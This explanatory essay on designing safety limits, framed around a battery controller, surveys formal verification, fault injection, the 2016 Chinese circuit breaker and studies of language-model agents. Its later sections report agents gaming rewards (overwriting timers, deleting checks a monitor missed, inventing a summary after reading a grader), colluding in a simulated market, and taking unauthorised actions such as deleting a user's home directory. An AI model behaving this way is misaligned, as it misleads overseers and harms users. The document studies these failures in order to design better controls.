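
Formal verification uses mathematics to check all possible behaviours of a model, while ordinary tests try only some of them. *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers at York, Sheffield and Bremen used formal verification to design a safety controller for a factory robot that works with a person and a welding machine.

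They first modelled the people, machines and hazards, including mistakes and sensor failures. In the model, the laser sensor that detects a person near the welder fails in 5% of cases. A program then searched for controllers that met the safety conditions, such as returning the process to a safe state after each detected hazard, and compared their risk and productivity. The chosen controller can slow the robot, restrict its force or stop it, and it can resume work when the person leaves.

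In the model, the average probability of avoiding an accident rose from 87% without the controller to 97% with it. In the worst situation, however, the probability stayed at 63%. The researchers also compared different responses, using their own scores:

| Response | Productivity | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| No safety controller | 64.19 | 291 |
| Always stop | 37.06 | 0 |
| Restrict force at the workbench, stop elsewhere | 44.75 | 9 |
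| Restrict force at the workbench, adapt speed in the protected area | 51.42 | 68 |

The last option is riskier than always stopping but 39% more productive. It is 20% less productive than having no safety controller. Compared with the third option, it is only 15% more productive, and its risk score is 68 instead of 9. The researchers consider the order of the risks more reliable than the exact numbers, many of which they had to estimate.

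They then converted a controller into working software and tested it in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the robot's workplace. The controller passed all 100 tests in which one person approached the workbench and then the welder at different times. But in another test, a second person walked up to the welder while the first was at the workbench, and the controller neither warned the second person nor stopped the welder. The model included only one person, so the verification didn't cover this case. Because of Covid-19 restrictions, the team did not test the controller on the physical robot.

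### Causing faults on purpose

In fault injection, engineers deliberately create faults and check whether the protections work. It can reveal wrong assumptions that a proof leaves untested. For the battery, the tests could include:

| Injected fault | Required result |
|---|---|
| One of three thermometers freezes at 46 °C | The limit follows the other two |
| Somebody resends a signed limit from an hour earlier | The programs reject it |
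| The trading program ignores its limit | The breaker opens if the total power stays too high |
| The safety controller sends 1,000 kW at every temperature | The breaker still opens before the cells overheat |

Engineers should also test combinations of faults, because an attacker may block a message and falsify a reading at the same time. With 20 possible faults, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Engineers can test most of these in simulation and use real equipment only for the most dangerous combinations.

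Tests on real equipment are still necessary. When Energy Queensland deliberately lowered the export limits for customers' homes, many homes exceeded them. The battery's engineers can test the real breaker safely by feeding a false high temperature into its sensor input while the cells are cool. Afterwards, a second person should check that the real sensor is connected again.

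## When an optimiser works around a limit, with evidence from language-model agents

A limit restricts only the quantity it applies to. Suppose a battery's safety controller lets the programs draw at most 500 kW from the battery, because drawing power warms the cells. Charging also warms them. If charging has no limit, the trading program can respond to a low price by charging the battery from the grid at 1,000 kW, which obeys the limit but may still overheat the cells.

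In the earlier notation, the program maximises *J(u)* while keeping *g(u)* within the limit, but the damage depends on a different function, *h(u)*. Tightening the limit rules out plans with a high *g*. If the most profitable remaining plan has a higher *h* than the previous one, the tighter limit makes the damage worse. The program is still working as designed, because it is meant to find the most profitable plan that the limit permits.

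Besides moving an activity to where nobody measures it, an optimiser can act before an expected limit takes effect or change the measurement. Much of the recent evidence comes from language-model agents, which are language models that repeatedly plan a step, carry it out with tools such as a command line, and check the result. When a model scores well by doing something its developers did not want, researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking.

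### Moving to what nobody measures

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, ran an experiment in which they knew exactly what the measurement missed. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on a puzzle that involves combining some numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model had to return its solution and the short program that tests it, and it earned full reward if the solution passed. It could therefore cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the check that each number appears only once, or swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only replaced tests.

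Without a penalty, the model replaced the test in most attempts. When the researchers deducted reward for every cheat the monitor flagged, the model completely stopped replacing the test, but it deleted the check in about 26% of attempts, up from 1.6% before this training. A developer relying on the monitor would have recorded no cheating.

The size of the penalty made little difference because the penalty never applied to the cheat that the monitor missed. A fixed penalty on the battery, by contrast, can fail because it is too small. A preparatory training step had made the model try cheats more consistently, so the 26% is a poor guide to how often other models would do this.

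Ward and colleagues' remedy keeps the reward unchanged and adds two sets of new parameters to the model. Attempts that the monitor flags update only one of these sets, which the researchers remove after training. Because the monitor no longer affects the reward, the model gains no extra reward by cheating in ways that the monitor can't detect. Cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero, and the share of puzzles that the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

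More simply, the battery's owner can limit both charging and discharging power. A temperature-triggered breaker also helps, because it works regardless of what warmed the cells.

### Acting before the limit arrives

If the safety controller sends its predicted limit along with the current one, the programs can plan better, but they can also sell more before the limit falls. For example, if the cells are at 45 °C without cooling and the programs draw 500 kW, the limit will fall to 500 kW in ten minutes. Given this forecast, the trading program brings later sales forward, raising the total draw to 800 kW until the falling limit forces it down. The cells warm faster, and the limit reaches 500 kW after about seven minutes instead of ten.

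Something similar may have happened on China's stock exchanges, which introduced a circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved by 5% from its previous close, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%.

The market fell through both thresholds on the first day. According to CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016), the first halt came at around 13:13, and prices plunged again once trading resumed. On 7 January the market fell through both thresholds much faster. SHINE's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market's plunge* (2016) reports a first halt at 9:42 and the final one at around 10:00, with only a few minutes of trading in between. China suspended the mechanism after four trading days, according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016).

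An investor who expects trading to stop has a reason to sell before it does. Each sale pushes the index closer to the threshold for a halt and gives other investors a stronger reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would have closed trading for the day, so the pressure to sell should have been greatest then.

Researchers disagree about whether this happened. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices and contributed to volatility. Other researchers, also using data from within the trading day, found no magnet effect. Xiang and Lu (2023), who analysed more than 30 million observations in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, describe the true effects of circuit breakers as controversial. Studies of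 daily price limits on individual shares offer only partial support for a magnet effect. According to VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect*, they found that prices accelerate towards an upper limit, but less strongly towards a lower one. The weaker finding is the relevant one here, because prices were falling in January 2016.

Investors had another reason to sell that week. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2016) explains that a six-month ban on sales by shareholders with more than 5% of a company was due to expire on 8 January. Some analysts expected these shareholders to sell more than a trillion yuan of shares. Other investors may have sold early to avoid the resulting fall in prices, which they would have done even without a circuit breaker. The speed of the second fall on 7 January fits a magnet effect, but two days of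 trading aren't enough evidence to separate these explanations.

For the battery, a gradual limit is safer than a sudden stop, because a program loses less when the limit falls and so gains less by acting beforehand. The safety controller could also limit the energy each program uses over the next ten minutes, so that a program that sold more now would have to sell less later.

### Changing the measurement

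A program that controls the battery's fans could cool the thermometer instead of the cells, even without write access to the safety controller.

Language models have done the equivalent in tests by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3, when asked to make a piece of code run faster, gamed the task in 6 of 24 runs, for example by overwriting the timer that measured the code's speed or by copying the grader's answer. In another example, a model replaced the function that checked its programs with one that always reported success, so its measured accuracy was 100%.

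The rate at which o3 gamed its tasks ranged from 0.7% of runs on one large set to every run on one research task. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on the research tasks as on the large set. METR suggests that the scoring function was easier to bypass in the research tasks because the model could see all of it. But these tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different.

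An agent can also distort a measurement without touching the software. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings. In one, a customer-service agent had to send every customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers checked whether it left out the link more often for angry customers. In another, an agent short of its sales quota could reach it by recording invalid sales. In a third, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise an article whose file was empty. It read the grading program, found that the program checked only the format, and invented a summary.

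Every model tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Reinforcement learning that trained models to reason through problems raised the rate of gaming by between 32% and 170% in four before-and-after pairs of models. The increase was much larger in coding tasks than in others, possibly because much of the training consists of coding tasks. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

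### A written ban and an enforced one

Designers can write a limit into an agent's instructions or enforce it outside the model, where it doesn't depend on how the agent interprets the text. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, could produce the same two goods. In each round they chose how much of each good to make, and a good's price fell as their combined output of it rose. They couldn't message each other, but they saw past prices, quantities and profits. Earlier research had found that such firms often divide the market without any agreement, so that each makes mostly one good and faces little competition.

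The researchers measured this collusion by how far each firm specialised and how unequal the market shares were. They measured inequality by adding the squares of the shares, so an even split between two firms gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 and a monopoly gives 1. They compared both measures with the values expected from firms that compete independently, then graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

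In one condition, the firms had no rules. In another, their instructions contained a written ban on collusion. In the third, a conventional program checked the public market data for signs of collusion and imposed escalating penalties: a warning, then fines rising from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and, as a last resort, suspension from the market. The firms also received a notice every round about their status and the penalties. Each condition had 90 runs across six combinations of models.

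| Condition | Runs with severe collusion (%) | Average grade (0 to 4) | Average total profit (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0 | 3.10 | 79,829 |
| Written ban | 44.4 | 3.02 | 76,711 |
| Enforced rules | 5.6 | 1.82 | 66,815 |

The enforced rules lowered the average grade in all six combinations. The written ban had no consistent effect, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more under the ban than without it.

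The researchers explain the result with a simple condition. Enforcement deters collusion if:

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ extra profit from collusion

If dividing the market earns an extra 1,000 dollars a round and the chance of a penalty is 50%, the penalty has to be at least 2,000 dollars to offset the gain. A written ban that carries no penalty can work only if the model follows it without the threat of one.

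However, the program issued 427 fines and only 12 suspensions, so the experiment gives little evidence about removing an agent's permissions. The program also had to act in 81 of the 90 runs. A market can recover from a few rounds of collusion, but the equivalent may destroy a battery. Because the firms received notices as well as fines, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the text of the notices.

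The program also checked for specialisation and unequal shares, the same measures the researchers used to grade collusion. Firms that switched to another form of collusion, such as both producing less of everything, might have received a better grade without competing harder. The program did check for firms that changed their output in step, and total profit fell, which suggests that collusion declined. But the fines account for some of the fall in profit.

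The researchers acknowledge that firms might learn to game the fixed thresholds. They also tested only two firms in a very simple market. The result is good evidence that, for several models, penalties can work where a bare prohibition fails. It doesn't show that severe collusion would fall to 5.6% in a real market.

### The case for text, and for permissions

Other experiments found larger effects from text. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, o3 cheated in all ten runs of one of METR's research tasks. Clearer instructions about what was forbidden did not help, but when they also warned that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification, o3 cheated in only three of ten runs. The project was small and its author considers the effect brittle, but a rule may work better when it comes with a stated consequence. That would be consistent with the market experiment. Nishimura-Gasparian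 and colleagues also found that telling models not to exploit specific features of a task substantially reduced gaming but did not end it.

Written instructions can also cover situations that nobody foresaw. Suppose an engineer finds that some of the battery's cells are swelling and writes, "Avoid anything that heats module 3, because its cells may be damaged." An agent that understands the reason could stop drawing power from the module, stop charging it and keep its fans running. A permission list that only limits the power drawn would cover only the first of these. Some instructions, such as "Be careful with this data", may be useful but are too vague for a permission list, because software can't easily check whether an agent has followed them.

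Unlike a written instruction, an enforced permission still works when the agent misunderstands the instruction or has a strong incentive to ignore it. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026) argue for dividing permissions so that no single agent can cause serious harm. For example, an agent that can read private mail, open untrusted web pages and send messages might leak secrets if a web page contains hostile instructions. If three agents each have one of these abilities, the leak has to pass through connections that other software can check. But the agents may recreate the dangerous combination by delegating work to each other.

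The battery's owner can use both software and text. The software should enforce the kilowatt limit and block irreversible actions, while the text explains the danger and covers whatever the software does not.

### Limits lost in delegation

In July 2026, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project folder. Codex passed work to a second agent, which deleted most of the user's home directory. The agent had full access to the files, but the user had not authorised the deletion.

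Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, who recount this incident, tested how often limits get lost in this way. They wrote 600 office tasks in which the user reserved some actions. For instance, an agent had to check supplier invoices and prepare the payments, but not send them before the user approved. The agents had tools for both. In some arrangements, supervisors divided the work and passed it down to the agents that used the tools. Averaged over five models, the results were:

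| Arrangement | Tasks completed (%) | Tasks with an unauthorised action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 85.1 | 0.4 |
| Eight agents of equal rank | 85.7 | 0.6 |
| One level of supervisors | 93.9 | 2.7 |
| Two levels | 98.1 | 11.7 |
| Three levels | 98.6 | 19.8 |

A single agent that read the user's own words almost always respected them, so a limit in text can work well when it reaches the agent that acts. More supervisors helped the agents finish more tasks, but the third level raised completion by less than one percentage point and unauthorised actions by eight points. Most losses happened the first time an agent passed the task on, however many levels there were. Arrangements with more levels also involved more messages and tool use, so depth alone may not explain the increase in unauthorised actions.

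Testing each model separately can miss the problem. Supervisor-led teams made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions in 1% of tasks, even though Sol often left out the limit when it delegated work. When Sol led a team of the weaker GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate was 24.9%. Companies have a financial reason to build mixed teams because weaker models are cheaper.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how the wording of a requirement changes when one agent summarises it for another. In the paper's example, a reviewer finds that a document needs security approval before anyone may send it. The next agent mentions the approval in its summary but calls it a formality, and the agent that reads the summary tries to send the document. When summaries left the question of approval to the next agent, 60.8% of runs ended in a forbidden action.

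They then took 64 handoff messages and tested ways to repair the damage. Without a repair, agents chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. The rate fell to zero when they restored four facts: that the agent must stop, what is missing, who can resolve it, and what to do instead. When they left out only the instruction to stop, the rate was 7%. It stayed at zero when they left out any one of the other three facts.

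An instruction at the last step to check for authorisation also worked, lowering the rate of forbidden actions to 1.6%. The messages were still damaged, so a later agent without that instruction could make the mistake again. All the tasks were synthetic, and the agents were told not to treat mere caveats as obstacles, which probably raised the rate of forbidden actions.

Xu and colleagues tested a check outside the agents that carry out the work. A separate agent reads the user's original request and writes a rule for every tool. Software then gives each attempted action two scores:

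| Score | Does the rule allow the tool? | Does the action fit the permitted scope? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Only after approval | Unclear |
| 2 | Never | No |

If the higher score is 0, the action goes ahead; at 1 the user has to confirm it, and at 2 the software blocks it. This check reduced unauthorised actions in every combination of models and lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points overall. Some unauthorised actions remained, perhaps partly because the main test automatically approved every request for confirmation.

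In another test, agents passed the rules from one to the next, and each agent could tighten them but not loosen them. This eliminated unauthorised actions but blocked up to 54.5% of the necessary ones, because agents couldn't foresee what later agents would need and tightened the rules too far. The battery's programs should therefore receive their limits directly from the safety controller or the coordinator rather than through another program's summary.

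### Five places where a limit can weaken

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this kind of loss constraint drift. They list five places where it can occur, with examples from agents that write software:

| Place | Example |
|---|---|
| Memory | A ban on deleting files outside one folder turns into advice to clean up irrelevant files |
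| Delegation | Permission to read settings becomes permission to edit them |
| Communication | A secret key ends up in an internal message |
| Records | The log shows that an agent deleted a file, but not who authorised it |
| Optimisation | An agent deletes a failing test and then reports success |

One proposal is to keep each critical limit as a signed record outside the agents, with a scope, a version and an expiry time. Software would check every critical action against the current version.

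One test of part of this idea used replays of 4,979 recorded runs in which agents handled private data. A filter on the final answer cut leaks there from 27.2% of runs to 2.9%, but 68.8% of runs still leaked data somewhere, mostly in messages between agents. Checking those messages and the agents' shared memory as well reduced the share of runs with any leak to 5.7%. The recorded agents couldn't react to the new checks, so the test can't show whether they would have found another route.

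A check can also be too strict. One version blocked all forbidden data but also removed all the information the final answers were allowed to contain. A more selective version kept all of that information, but 1.7% of runs exposed more data than permitted. Li and colleagues accept that many human wishes will never become exact rules, and that checking every step would slow agents down. They would reserve strict checks for actions such as deleting files, delegating work and sending data outside, and leave some other decisions to people.

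### Between organisations

Suppose the battery's limit falls to 500 kW and the trading company's agent moves its remaining sales to a neighbour's battery. Both batteries stay within their limits, but the transformer they share overloads. Neither owner can prevent this alone, because each controls only one battery.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, analyses such failures according to who can set rules for the agents involved. If one organisation runs every agent, it can change or stop any of them. If several organisations share a platform, they can agree on common rules, but each has its own interests and none controls the whole. On the open internet, there is no central authority, and failures can spread through whole populations of agents. An organisation therefore has to work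 out where its control ends before it deploys an agent. The two battery owners would need a limit from the grid operator, which can measure the load on the transformer.

Organisations also need to tell each other when a risk changes. They can do so through the Shared Signals Framework, a standard for sending security events between online services. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved its final version in September 2025, together with a set of message types. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines one called Risk Level Change, which identifies a user, device, session or other entity and gives its current risk as LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH. The sender should also include a reason, such as a password found in a data breach.

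Services that receive the message can reduce access for "human or robotic users", so a company could use the message to restrict an AI agent's account. According to SailPoint's *Enhancement*, the software company has added support for these messages to its access-management product. The OpenID Foundation reports that many companies demonstrated the wider framework at an event in December 2024. These reports are evidence of use in managing logins and access rights, but not in controlling physical equipment.

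For a battery, the standard would have to make the time of the change a compulsory part of the message, rather than an optional one. The sender and receiver would also have to agree on how many kilowatts each level allows, as with OpenADR's levels.
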